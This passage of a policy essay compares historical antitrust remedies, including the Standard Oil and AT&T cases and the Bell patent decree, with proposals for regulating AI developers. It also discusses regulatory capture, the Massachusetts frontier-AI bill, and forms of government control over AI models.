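4. So forcing those companies to share, or publishing weights to the same effect, should bring similar gains.

Surprisingly good evidence supports the second premise, at least for some remedies. The third premise is disputed, and the conclusion depends on how closely a model resembles an oil pipeline, a telephone network or a patent.

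A monopoly is a firm with no close rival in its market. US law lets a firm reach that position by having a better product. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids it to gain or keep the position by shutting out competitors. A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two. If *C*(*Q*) is the cost of producing a quantity *Q*, this means that

*C*(*Q*₁ + *Q*₂) < *C*(*Q*₁) + *C*(*Q*₂)

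Water supply is the usual example of a natural monopoly, since a second set of pipes down the same street is mostly waste. An essential facility is something that rivals must use to reach customers and can't reasonably build for themselves. A common carrier, such as a railway, must serve anyone who pays, on equal terms. Compulsory licensing requires a patent holder to let others use its inventions, either free or for a reasonable fee.

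### Standard Oil

Standard Oil refined about 90% of American oil around 1880. It owned most of the pipelines and obtained secret rebates from railways, so rival refiners paid more to move each barrel. Watzinger and Schnitzer (2022), in *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation*, call oil transport the industry's essential facility at that time. Standard used its control of transport to exclude competitors in refining and exploration.

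In 1911 the Supreme Court upheld an order splitting Standard Oil into 34 companies. By then new oilfields had brought in competitors, and Standard's share of refining had fallen to about two-thirds. At first the same shareholders owned all of the new companies, and two of the largest, which became Exxon and Mobil, merged again in 1999.

Watzinger and Schnitzer estimate that after the break-up, patenting in oil-related technologies rose by 14.9% compared with similar technologies (95% confidence interval 5.3% to 24.6%). Cars were also creating new demand for petrol in those years, and the comparison can only partly remove that influence.

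Kerosene got cheaper for much of the time that Standard Oil dominated refining, so falling prices don't rule out market power. This matters for AI because the price of any given AI capability has fallen quickly.

### AT&T as a regulated monopoly

AT&T ran most of the American telephone network, known as the Bell System. In 1913 it settled an antitrust case by promising to connect independent telephone companies to its long-distance lines, sell its stake in the telegraph company Western Union, and stop buying competing telephone companies without government approval. In return, the government left the company intact. State commissions regulated its rates, and from 1934 a federal commission did too.

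Regulators used rate-of-return regulation, which allows a company to collect enough revenue to cover its expenses *E* plus a permitted return *s* on its invested capital *K*. Allowed revenue is therefore *E* + *sK*. This stops a monopolist from charging whatever customers will bear, but gives it little reason to save money.

By 1956 AT&T controlled 98% of long-distance telephone facilities and 85% of local ones. Its manufacturing arm, Western Electric, made more than 90% of telephone equipment and sold it to the local Bell companies. The government had sued in 1949 to separate Western Electric from AT&T and split the manufacturer into three competing firms. The Defense Department, which relied on Bell's research, lobbied against the breakup. A consent decree, which is a court-enforced settlement, ended the case in January 1956. AT&T kept Western Electric, but had to stay out of every business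 except telecommunications and license all its existing patents for free, though it could charge reasonable royalties on later ones.

The decree freed 7,820 patents, or 1.3% of all US patents then in force. Most came from Bell Labs, which had invented the transistor and the solar cell. More than half had their main use outside telecommunications.

### What happened when Bell's patents became free

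In *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017) measured how much other inventors built on this technology. A new patent has to cite the earlier patents it builds on, so they counted how often other companies' patents cited Bell's. They then had to estimate how often those companies would have cited Bell without the decree.

For this they matched each Bell patent with patents from other firms that came out in the same year, belonged to the same technology class and had received as many citations before 1949. They used only Bell patents from before 1949, so that the lawsuit could not have influenced what Bell chose to patent. That left 4,533 Bell patents and 70,180 comparison patents. From 1949 to 1954 the two groups received citations at almost the same rate. The comparison then looks like this:

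| Citations per patent per year | 1949–1954 | 1955–1960 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bell patents | 0.179 | 0.135 | −0.044 |
| Comparison patents | 0.183 | 0.119 | −0.064 |

Annual citations fell in both groups because patents receive fewer as they age, but the drop was 0.020 smaller for Bell's patents. Without the decree, Bell's patents should have received about 0.115 citations a year, so the decree raised the rate by roughly 17%. The treatment period starts in 1955 because Bell had offered in 1954 to license all its patents for reasonable royalties, so companies could already expect a settlement.

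General Electric, Westinghouse and RCA already had licensing agreements with Bell, and the decree excluded them from the free licences. If a general surge of interest in electronics had caused the increase in citations of Bell, these three companies should have cited it more too. They didn't, and the result held when Watzinger and colleagues added a fourth company with its own arrangement. Young, small firms and individual inventors accounted for about 70% of the increase. Their citations rose by 32%, compared with 6% for everyone else.

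There was no increase in telecommunications, the industry the lawsuit was about. Rivals could now use Bell's inventions to build telephones, but the local Bell companies still bought from Western Electric and refused to connect anyone else's equipment. The free technology helped in industries where Bell did not control access to customers.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. *Antitrust, Patents, and Cumulative Innovation* puts the rise in citations at only 7% and the rise in patenting in the affected fields at 17%. The journal version of *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) again finds a lasting increase only outside telecommunications.

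An AI developer might also react to forced sharing more strongly than Bell did. Bell built on its own patents slightly less after 1956, though this offset only part of the gain from other companies building on them. Watzinger and colleagues think Bell's response was small because regulators allowed it a return on its capital whatever happened to its patents. OpenAI and Anthropic have no such protection. The decree also let Bell charge royalties on new patents.

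### The break-up of AT&T

The Justice Department sued Bell again in 1974. Bell still had more than 85% of local service, 85% of long-distance service and 82% of equipment. Competitors complained that Bell's local companies wouldn't connect their telephones or their long-distance calls.

Watzinger and Schnitzer describe how regulation itself may have encouraged Bell to exclude rivals. A cap on local charges limited what Bell could earn from the network, which gave it a motive to keep competitors out of equipment and long-distance service, where the rules were looser. William Baxter, the official in charge of the case, believed that regulation created such incentives and refused to settle for less than a breakup of the company.

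In 1982 AT&T agreed to give up its local companies, which became seven regional firms on January 1, 1984. The regional firms had to give every long-distance company equal access to their networks and could not make equipment. The breakup soon affected suppliers, and Western Electric's share of the Bell companies' equipment purchases fell from 92% in 1982 to 58% in 1986. The number of firms making telephone and telegraph apparatus rose from 259 in 1982 to 403 in 1987.

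Telecommunications patenting rose by 19% relative to similar technologies (confidence interval 7% to 31%). Bell's own patenting fell by about a quarter, but Watzinger and Schnitzer found no fall in its most important inventions. Research spending in the industry also jumped, which suggests that companies were doing more research, not just filing more patents for the same work. The industry later partly re-merged, and in 2005 one of the regional companies bought AT&T and took its name.

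In 1956 the government made Bell share its technology but let it keep control of the network, and innovation rose everywhere except in telecommunications. Innovation rose in telecommunications too after the government separated the network in 1984.

### Microsoft

Microsoft's power came from Windows, which ran on well over 90% of personal computers in the late 1990s. Developers wrote programs for Windows because customers had it, and customers bought it because it had the programs. The browser threatened this cycle because programs that ran inside it could work on any operating system. The advocacy group Public Knowledge describes the operating system as the gate for businesses that made computer products, and says Microsoft recognised that the browser would be the next one.

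Microsoft tied its own browser to Windows and used contracts to discourage computer makers and internet providers from promoting its rival, Netscape. The government sued in 1998. In 2000 a judge ordered Microsoft to split into two companies, one for the operating system and one for everything else. In 2001 an appeals court agreed that Microsoft had illegally protected its monopoly but threw out the break-up order. The settlement that followed made Microsoft disclose technical interfaces so that other companies' software could work with Windows. It also let computer makers install and promote competing programs.

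The Microsoft settlement came too late to help Netscape. Microsoft's browser went on to take more than 90% of the market, and Windows remained dominant on desktop computers. But Google and others built large businesses on the web without Microsoft shutting them out. Some people credit the case with making Microsoft more cautious, which is plausible but hard to prove. The method used to measure the effects of the Bell case is hard to apply here, because the Microsoft settlement didn't free a set of patents that researchers could count, and smartphones changed the market soon afterwards.

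All these cases were slow. The second AT&T suit took ten years to produce a break-up, a period that would span many generations of AI models. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, argue for setting rules in advance, partly for this reason. They also warn that waiting gives companies time to entrench themselves. But a rule written for one market structure can stay in force long after that structure has gone.

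### The same remedies for AI

Narechania and Sitaraman divide the AI industry into four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. They find heavy concentration in chips and cloud computing, and a small group of large firms behind the many applications that customers see. Choosing a remedy therefore means answering two questions that Sitaraman (2026) raises in *AI as a Public Utility*: which layers warrant regulation, and which tools of utility law suit each. He quotes OpenAI's Sam Altman, who foresees intelligence becoming a utility "like electricity or water".

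| Remedy | Past example | Possible use in AI | Effect of publishing weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Break-up | AT&T, 1984 | Separate cloud companies from the models they own | Leaves ownership as it was |
| Duty to serve everyone | Railways, telephone networks | Make developers or clouds offer every customer equal terms | Gives everyone a copy, though hosts may still refuse customers |
| Price regulation | Local telephone charges | Cap the price per token | Lets hosts compete on price |
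| Forced sharing | Bell's patents, 1956 | Order a developer to license or publish its weights | Has much the same effect, but the developer chooses it |

*Break-up.* For AI, Narechania and Sitaraman are most interested in separating cloud computing from the layers above it. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent computers to model developers while selling models of their own. A 1906 American law addressed a similar conflict by forbidding railways to carry most goods in which they had a stake. Separation is also easy to enforce, because an inspector only needs to check whether the company owns the forbidden business. Tech Policy Press' *Antitrust enforcement can deflate the AI bubble before the public pays* goes further and calls for companies to unwind their shareholdings in one another. The stake in Anthropic alone added $16.8 billion to Amazon's earnings in the first quarter of 2026.

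*A duty to serve.* This remedy lets a company keep both businesses but requires it to treat its competitors as it treats itself. *AI Neutrality* (2026) proposes such a requirement for developers that sell access to their models. Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026), in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, would bar unjust discrimination in price, speed or quality. They worry about start-ups that build on a model whose developer then launches, buys or invests in a competing product. Such a start-up is a little like a telephone maker that had to ask Bell for a connection.

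This duty would be hard to enforce, because a developer can slow a competitor's requests or send them to a weaker model, and an outsider may not notice. Anthropic quietly downgraded certain requests in June 2026, and a regulator enforcing a neutrality rule would have had to decide whether this was a legitimate safeguard or unfair treatment.

Price regulation is the remedy that fits AI worst. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and $5 billion to serve over its one-year life, and brings in $10 billion. A regulator who allowed those costs plus a 10% return on the training money would cap revenue at $6.1 billion. But the other $3.9 billion may be paying for research, failed training runs and the next model. If the regulator leaves those costs out, the developer can't afford them. If the regulator counts them all, the cap hardly restrains the price and the developer gains from inflating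 its costs. A cap on models alone would also give developers the incentive that Baxter saw at AT&T, to make their money by favouring their own applications.

*Forced sharing.* Publishing weights resembles the 1956 decree more than any other old remedy. In both cases, people who didn't pay for the research can build on the result, and small firms can do so without negotiating. Narechania and Sitaraman also propose a milder version, a common interface that would let customers switch between developers' models without rewriting their software. This resembles the Microsoft settlement and the rules that let people keep their telephone numbers when they change phone companies.

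A court made Bell open all its existing patents because it was dominant, but AI developers have so far published models voluntarily, each deciding which to publish, when, and under what licence. The leading firms have the most to lose by publishing, so most of the firms that do it are behind them. Voluntary publication works well as a way for these firms to compete with the leaders, but a court cannot rely on it to open the models of a firm that has too much power.

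The 1956 result also suggests that open weights will help least where one company controls access to customers. Narechania and Sitaraman warn that the companies that control chips and cloud computing can favour their own products over open models. They give the example of Amazon, which launched its own database service in 2019 based on the open-source database MongoDB, and so profited from others' work. If one cloud company controlled access to business customers, it could treat makers of open models much as Bell treated makers of telephones. Several clouds currently compete to host open models, so this is more a future risk than a current problem.

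### Is a frontier model a natural monopoly?

The case for utility regulation is strongest if competition can't last. Narechania has argued that it may not last, because training a model is expensive and answering one more question is cheap, so the average cost per question falls as a developer gains customers. Those customers also supply data that can improve the model and attract more customers.

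Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, reject both parts. On their rough figures, spending $1 billion on training and about $5 billion on computing to serve customers brings in more than $10 billion, which leaves room for several firms. They also think user data matters less than it did, because developers now improve models largely by having them attempt problems with checkable answers, so the scarce resource is well-designed problems. Customers may also want more than one model if one is better at mathematics and another at code.

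Goldstein and Salib's main argument is that followers can catch up cheaply. GPT-4 cost over $100 million to train. Less than two years later, DeepSeek released its stronger V3 model, which cost just over $5 million to train, not counting the research that led up to it. Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability halves every eight months. If the cost of building a nineteenth-century railway had fallen at that rate, they argue, a competitor could have laid its track for $12.5 million two years after the first company spent $100 million.

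Under the strict definition, however, a model still has the cost structure of a natural monopoly. With the figures above, one firm could serve the market for $6 billion, while two firms that each trained an equally good model would spend $7 billion between them, because the duplicate training run adds a sixth to the cost. Goldstein and Salib show that this waste is worth paying for, because rivalry produces better models and the cost of catching up falls over time.

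If a developer publishes a model's weights, several companies can compete to serve it, which costs little, without repeating the expensive training. The 1984 break-up of AT&T similarly separated the telephone network from the businesses that used it. But regulators made sure someone paid for the network, while nobody guarantees that a developer will recover the cost of training a model it gives away.

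Developers that follow the leaders may also keep their costs down partly through distillation. If governments stop unlawful distillation, as both sides of the July 2026 dispute wanted, followers will probably need more time and money, and the argument that AI is not a natural monopoly will weaken.

Goldstein and Salib would do nothing for now, even if AI turned out to be a natural monopoly. They draw on the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who found that innovation is greatest when firms face enough competition to push them but can still profit from a lead. A frontier developer that earns high profits for a few months until others catch up may be close to that level of competition. They think utility regulation would be disastrous when even experts disagree about how to improve the technology, because it means letting one firm dominate and having the government set its price and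 quality.

This objection works well against price caps but less well against neutrality rules, which can apply to several competing firms and don't require anyone to predict the technology. Goldstein and Salib also leave chips and cloud computing out of their analysis and take no position on how concentrated those markets will remain. Narechania and Sitaraman think the case for separation is strongest in those layers. Both views could be right, in which case a government that wants to regulate part of the AI industry like the telephone network should look to chips and cloud computing rather than models.

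### Where the analogy fails

No developer now dominates the frontier as Standard Oil and Bell dominated their industries. Several compete there, and others follow within months. A frontier model therefore fits the definition of an essential facility poorly, because competitors keep building their own. This competition could weaken. Gahntz (2026), in *Who Wins AI?*, regards the market's structure as unsettled and sketches four outcomes, from cheap, interchangeable models to an industry that only the largest technology companies can afford. Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, warns that a crash like those in the railway industry could let dominant firms absorb their rivals. Merger control is the appropriate remedy for that danger, and a regulator can use it without first deciding whether AI is a natural monopoly.

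Monopoly law deals with prices and exclusion, so it does little to stop someone from using a model to attack a hospital's computers. Some of its remedies could make such attacks harder to prevent. Under a duty to serve everyone, a company needs a good reason to turn a customer away. American freight railways, for instance, have to carry chlorine even when they would rather not, and separate safety rules govern how they carry it. A neutrality rule for AI would also need separate safety rules, setting out which requests a developer may refuse.

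Concentration can also help regulators. Narechania and Sitaraman suggest using the industry's bottlenecks to prevent misuse, for example by making cloud or model companies liable for what their customers do, or by requiring users to have a licence. Such measures work only while users depend on these companies. Once a model's weights are published, anyone with suitable hardware can run it without them, which is why open weights appeal to customers who fear a monopoly and worry officials who fear an attack.

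Antitrust law can hinder safety more directly. If leading developers agreed to slow down together, they would be restricting output, as a cartel does. AI companies have asked for an antitrust exemption so that they can hold safety talks. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call this request a ruse and propose a way to structure the talks without an exemption. In *An ‘AI OPEC’ is unlikely*, Hoffman (2026) doubts that such rivals could hold a cartel together and notes that Mark Zuckerberg wants no part of one. Such rivalry protects customers from high prices but makes a voluntary slowdown less likely to last.

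The comparison with 1956 is weakest on whether a mistaken decision to share can be reversed. Bell's patents were public before the decree, so anyone could already read how the transistor worked, and the free licence added permission to make and sell it. A closed model's weights are secret, so publishing them gives others the model's capabilities. The patents also expired after 17 years, and the court could exclude particular companies from the free licences and change its order. It did change the order in 1982, when the agreement to break up AT&T formally replaced the 1956 decree. No court can revise the release of weights in this way.

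A government that wanted the benefits of the 1956 decree, but in a form it could reverse, could order a dominant developer to license its weights to competing hosts. The hosts would compete on price, as they do with open models, but each would have to monitor use and would lose the weights if it broke the terms. Customers who want privacy or independence would gain less from this than from publication, and a single leak would make the weights public. Licensing would still address much of the complaint about market power, and the government could reverse the order as long as the weights had not leaked.

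## Whether safety rules favour large firms

The old remedies for monopoly work only if governments regulate on the public's behalf. George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that every industry has a reason to want the state's help, because the state can tax, forbid and compel. He concluded that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit. People now call this regulatory capture, though Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler never used the phrase in the 1971 paper.

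Stigler thought industries would usually rather have limits on new competitors than cash, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who then share it, while a licensing rule keeps them out. For example, the board that licensed American airlines had not allowed any new major carriers since its creation in 1938. He admitted some exceptions, such as heavy taxes on whiskey. Even so, an essay on ProMarket, a website run from his university, lists overclaiming first among the paper's weaknesses.

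People who accuse an AI company of capture often run three claims together:

1. The company supports a rule because it expects to profit.
2. The rule raises its rivals' costs by more than its own.
3. The rule is therefore bad for the public.

A rule can be good for the public even if a company supports it for selfish reasons and its rivals suffer. Stigler's own study of truck weights gives an example. Around 1930, trucks were taking short-distance freight from American railways, and the railways fought back partly through state limits on truck weights. The limits raised truckers' costs, but heavy trucks also damage roads, so a state with poor roads could reasonably want a low limit even if railways had lobbied for it.

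Stigler compared the limits across states and found that they were tighter where railways depended on short hauls and where farmers had few trucks, which suggests that lobbying mattered. They were also tighter where fewer roads had a good surface, which is consistent with states wanting to protect their roads. Together, these three factors explained about half of the variation in the limits for four-wheel trucks.

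Texas and Louisiana limited trucks that served two or more railway stations to 7,000 pounds of cargo, but let trucks that served only one station, and so didn't compete with the railway, carry 14,000. A truck does the same damage to a road however many stations it serves, so the rule makes sense only as protection for railways. The details of a rule are a better guide to its purpose than who lobbied for it, because they show whether it is aimed at a harm or at a competitor.

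Even a good rule can reduce competition. Conversable Economist (2022) summarises the economist Sam Peltzman's examples, including drug approval and the American banking reforms of 2010. Large drug companies can afford to prove a medicine safe far more easily than small ones, and many small banks closed under the new rules. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, makes the same point about restaurants. Chains probably find hygiene and labour rules easier to follow, but the public is better off with the rules, and San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants. This comparison understates the risk for AI, because a city with thousands of restaurants can lose a few hundred without much effect on prices, while only a handful of developers build frontier models.

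### The charge against the closed laboratories

David Sacks accuses Anthropic of using fear of AI to win strict rules that only it can easily meet, eliminating start-ups and open models as competitors. Kahn reports that in August 2026 Sacks called the agency that would enforce such rules "a DMV for AI", after the state offices that issue American driving licences. He predicted that models would wait in long queues for approval and that China would gain an advantage, because he didn't expect it to adopt the same constraints.

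Anthropic has a commercial interest in the outcome. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) described it as alone in defending the closed business model that OpenAI and Google also depend on. *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays* objects that Anthropic restricted developers from using Claude Fable 5 to build competing language models. That restriction is harder to justify on safety grounds than the accompanying limits on hacking and biological weapons.

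Other evidence of motive is weaker. *Anthropic Employees Donate Over $64,000 To Massachusetts State Campaigns* (Beale, 2026) reports donations made while the state's legislature was considering AI rules. But employees who sincerely feared AI would have supported the same politicians. Economists call an alliance between sincere and self-interested supporters of a rule "bootleggers and Baptists", after the illegal alcohol sellers and the churchgoers who both wanted bars to close on Sundays.

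Amodei denies that protecting Anthropic's business is his goal. He says the company tries to design proposals that slow frontier developers and help smaller ones, by exempting firms with low revenue or small training budgets, or models with limited abilities. The testing he proposed in July would apply to both open and closed models. Outsiders can't verify his motives, but they can check how a rule would affect competitors, so these replies are more useful than his denial.

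In the Techdirt article *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, Masnick (2026) argues that the company still wants to ban everything that makes such models good. His main complaint is about the opposition to distillation, which he regards as a form of learning from others' work, much like reading. He calls it nonsense for Treasury Secretary Bessent to describe distillation as theft. He considers complaints about distillation hypocritical because all the frontier developers trained their models on whatever information they could get. Anthropic had to pay authors a large settlement over a library of pirated books. Masnick expects open models to become basic infrastructure, as Linux did, and thinks American restrictions would leave foreign developers to supply it.

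Masnick's headline overstates what the testing proposal would do, since people could still download, change and run any model that passed. It is more accurate about distillation and chips. According to Amodei, distillation keeps Chinese developers close to the frontier. If governments stopped it, the best open models would probably arrive later and be weaker, and closed developers could charge more in the meantime. Exempting small firms wouldn't prevent this, because customers would still lose the strongest open models.

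That shows the harm to competitors, but not that the public would lose overall. Anthropic's own past copying makes its complaint look hypocritical, but it doesn't show that copying is harmless. Copying could also deter investment in the next model, which is Ball's worry about open weights. The signatories of the July letter accept legal remedies against unlawful copying, so they are closer to Amodei on the principle than Masnick is.

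An open model can fail a safety test that an equally capable closed model passes, because only a closed developer can rely on filters and monitoring. This would hurt open developers, but unlike the Texas truck rule, it would reflect a difference in potential harm, provided that the testers measured what an attacker could really do with each model. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), calls a capability threshold with exemptions for smaller developers "the right structure". It adds that a rich laboratory can absorb the costs more easily than a small open-source team, and that laboratories shouldn't set the threshold alone.

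### What the letter's signatories sell

Supporters of open weights have commercial interests too. theCUBE Research's *Jensen Just Made the Ammunition Free* describes what the letter's early signatories stand to gain: chip sales for Nvidia, cloud business for Microsoft, and cheap models to build on for application companies such as Replit and Box. The writer discloses that his own firm helps organisations run downloaded models. The full list of signatories on Microsoft's copy of the letter supports his account. It includes the chip makers AMD and Intel, the hosting companies Fireworks and Together AI, and large potential customers such as Uber and DoorDash. A few signatories, such as the non-profit research group EleutherAI, have less to sell.

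Stigler expected this kind of lobbying. He wrote that industries seek help for products that complement their own, as airlines did when they supported federal subsidies for airports. Open models complement Nvidia's chips in roughly the same way. Many of the letter's signatories sell chips or rent out computers, so they would also benefit if governments paid for the wider access to computing power requested in the letter. theCUBE Research considers the passage on distillation more valuable to the signatories than the rest of the letter, because challengers use the technique to catch up without paying for a full training run.

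Lobbying against a rule can harm the public as much as lobbying for one. If a developer avoids a test and its model is then used to attack a hospital, the hospital and its patients are harmed. But the signatories' interests don't prove the letter wrong, and the same is true of Anthropic's interests and its proposals. A company's products don't reliably predict its position either. OpenAI signed the letter in July even though it sells mostly closed models. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reports that both companies had been warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models.

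### Two versions of a Massachusetts bill

Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading closed laboratories, supported different versions of a Massachusetts bill. If such laboratories were using regulation together to exclude competitors, they would probably support the same rules. According to Axios, Anthropic backed a version that required independent testing for catastrophic risks every six months, with public reports on the findings, and let the attorney general sue companies that didn't comply. In July 2026, OpenAI endorsed a weaker version without these provisions.

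The state Senate chose strict rules. It attached them to an economic development package that it passed just after midnight on July 24, as Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Senators pad $575 million economic development bill* (2026) reported. An amendment set out in the Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224* (2026) would require large frontier developers to:

- publish a report on the catastrophic risks of their models and update it at least every 180 days
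- hire an independent auditor every year to check that they comply with the law
- hire independent evaluators at least every 120 days to assess the risks themselves, with access to the developer's most capable models

The evaluators would publish their findings, but according to Ryan (2026), in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*, the state could not use the results to halt development.

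Anthropic called the Massachusetts proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country". OpenAI preferred Illinois's standard, under which an annual audit mainly checks whether a developer follows its own safety guidelines. Donnie Fowler, OpenAI's head of state policy, compared the Illinois audit to a yearly car inspection and the Massachusetts evaluations to taking the engine apart and rebuilding it. OpenAI also warned that the Massachusetts evaluations would delay models that help defend against cyberattacks. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reported that Google opposed the Massachusetts rules too. OpenAI and Anthropic had already backed opposing Illinois bills on developers' liability, according to Fortune (2026).

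This disagreement is evidence against the idea that closed laboratories want one set of rules to protect them all, but each laboratory could still be acting in its own interest. Anthropic could gain from an expensive rule if it already did more of the required work than OpenAI and Google, and OpenAI has an obvious interest in fewer evaluations. But the Massachusetts rules would be a poor way to exclude start-ups, because they apply only to large developers. An earlier bill from the same sponsor set the threshold at annual revenue above $500 million, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50. Sacks's prediction of queues doesn't fit these rules well either, since developers wouldn't need an evaluator's approval before releasing a model.

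The rules may never take effect. The House passed its own version of the package without them. Mendelsohn (2026), in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*, writes that negotiators were still stuck on December 3. Bills expire if they don't reach the governor before the session ends on January 5, 2027. The House majority leader told Lisinski (2026, *Lower your expectations*) that he didn't expect the legislature to finish all 13 outstanding bills.

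### Who bears a fixed cost

Suppose rules like those in Massachusetts cost each developer $10 million a year: $2 million for each of three evaluations, $1 million for an audit and $3 million for staff. These amounts are assumptions, and the real ones could be much higher or lower. If the fixed cost *F* is about the same for every developer, its share of annual revenue *R* is *F*/*R*. The largest developer below has about the revenue of Anthropic, which was earning at a rate of $65 billion a year in August 2026.

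| Annual revenue | Cost if everyone must comply | Cost with an exemption below $500 million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $65 billion | 0.015% of revenue | 0.015% of revenue |
| $600 million | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| $400 million | 2.5% | None |
| $20 million | 50% | None |

Without an exemption, the smallest developer would probably give up or sell itself to a larger one. The exemption solves that problem, but the $600 million company still pays a share of its revenue more than 100 times as large as Anthropic's. The exemption also penalises growth. A company that keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar it earns would need another $50 million of revenue to offset the cost of losing the exemption.

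Delay could cost far more than fees. A closed model might earn $2 billion a month until an open model matches it. If a compulsory test delays the closed model by a month while its exempt competitor arrives on schedule, the developer loses $2 billion, or 200 times the assumed annual cost. If the competitor is also delayed by a month, the developer keeps its full lead. A leading closed laboratory therefore has a commercial reason to want tests to cover open models, apart from any safety reasons.

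Lawmakers can base an exemption on revenue, computing power or capability, and each choice favours different developers. Revenue is easy to measure, and a revenue threshold protects start-ups and universities. But a developer that gives its best model away may earn little, so the threshold could exempt a powerful open model while covering a closed model of equal capability. Meta and Amazon also publish weights, but their revenue would be well above the threshold.

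A threshold based on training computation is hardest on developers at the frontier, who need the most computation. Followers can do the same work later with less. If the computation needed for a given ability halves every eight months, as in the estimate that Goldstein and Salib cite, in two years a developer could match a model at today's threshold with an eighth of the computation. That developer would be exempt unless lawmakers kept lowering the threshold, and distillation would reduce the computation needed even further.

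A threshold based on capability tracks danger most closely, and it is the basis Amodei prefers for mandatory testing. But someone has to test a model to find out whether it crosses the threshold, so even a small developer may face some cost. The exemption would also cover fewer developers over time. The best open models are three to five months behind the frontier, so a threshold set at today's frontier would catch several open developers within half a year, and eventually start-ups and universities. Lawmakers could raise the threshold as the frontier advances, but that could exempt models that are still dangerous, such as one that can help make a biological weapon.

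A government could keep a strict capability threshold and still protect small developers by spreading the cost. The Massachusetts amendment tells the attorney general to provide public money for evaluators or arrange pooled funding, if the legislature funds this. If the $65 billion and $600 million developers in the table shared their combined $20 million bill in proportion to revenue, each would pay about 0.03% of its revenue, and the smaller company's cost would fall from $10 million to about $180,000. The developers also wouldn't choose and pay their own evaluators, which would make it harder for them to capture the process.

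## State control of AI models

Regulatory capture puts the state's powers at the service of companies. Many supporters of open weights also fear the opposite, a government that controls AI companies and uses their models for its own ends. How serious that danger is depends on how much control the government has. These are the main forms, roughly from weakest to strongest:

| Form of control | What the government can do | Example |
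| --- | --- | --- |
| Disclosure | Make developers report what they know about a model's risks | The risk reports in the Massachusetts Senate's amendment |
| Testing | Examine the model itself | The British and American assessment of Kimi K3 |
| Licensing | Forbid a release until officials approve it | The approval of new medicines |
| Power to block or withdraw | Stop a particular release, or take a model away from people already using it | The US export controls of June 2026 |
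| Public ownership | Own a developer, or build models itself | The Swiss national model |
| Ban on further development | Forbid anyone to train models beyond a certain ability | A global pause |

Licensing requires a developer to wait for official approval, whereas a power to block lets it proceed until officials object. A power to block can hurt customers more, although it sounds milder, because businesses may already depend on the model by the time officials act.

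Public ownership could be mild, such as a public model that competes with private ones and takes nothing from anyone, or extreme, such as nationalising a leading laboratory, which would give the state its unreleased models too. Someone who fears government power might prefer a ban, because it would bind the state as well as companies, but a ban would also need other countries to join. According to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), Anthropic repeated its calls for a global pause in June 2026, and the Trump administration finds the idea unacceptable.

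### Why governments should or shouldn't decide

The argument for state authority is about who answers to whom:

1. A frontier model can harm people who never chose to use it.
2. Its developer decides how much of that risk to accept, and answers mainly to its investors.
3. Voters can remove a government, and courts and legislatures can make it explain itself.
4. So the government should have the final say on whether a dangerous model reaches the public.

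One argument for state control of AI models is that companies will make the decisions if the government doesn't. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, describes how responsibility for preventing misuse is moving to the companies, which have to watch their users and guess their intentions. He notes that these companies know more about the technology than governments do, but also have commercial reasons to make the wrong choice. Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases.

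Elections alone are not enough to make the third premise true. Voters can't judge a decision they never hear about, and a court can hardly review an order that gives no reasons. Officials who apply a published law and have to defend their decisions before a judge are much more accountable than officials who send private letters. The premise also doesn't cover foreigners, such as Germans whose hospital relies on an American model, because they can't vote in American elections.

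The case against state authority starts from the same worry about unaccountable power. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, argued that the history of technology gives more reason to fear the people who control a technology than the technology itself. A state already has police, tax records and an army. If it alone could use the strongest models, it could read its citizens' messages, find its critics and plan against them, and they would have nothing comparable to defend themselves with.

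A government that runs no models could also misuse the power to approve them. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, points out that officials who can hold up a laboratory's revenue can demand concessions. They might begin with reasonable safety requests and move on to what a model may say. Developers are easy to pressure because a delay uses up part of the few months they have before rivals catch up.

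### The June 2026 order and the withdrawal

The United States tried a weak form of control and a strong one within ten days. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which gave national security agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' hacking abilities. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".

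Developers can then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and can choose those partners together with officials. Under one clause, none of this authorises compulsory licensing. Just Security argues that the president couldn't have created a licensing system anyway without an existing statute or a new law from Congress.

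Trump had planned to sign an earlier version of the order in May with technology executives present, but the White House cancelled the ceremony hours beforehand, reportedly after calls from David Sacks and others. Lawfare reports that their loudest objection was that the order would slow American developers in the race with China. A narrower concern was that voluntary review could become a licensing requirement. The version Trump signed twelve days later shortened the access period from 90 days.

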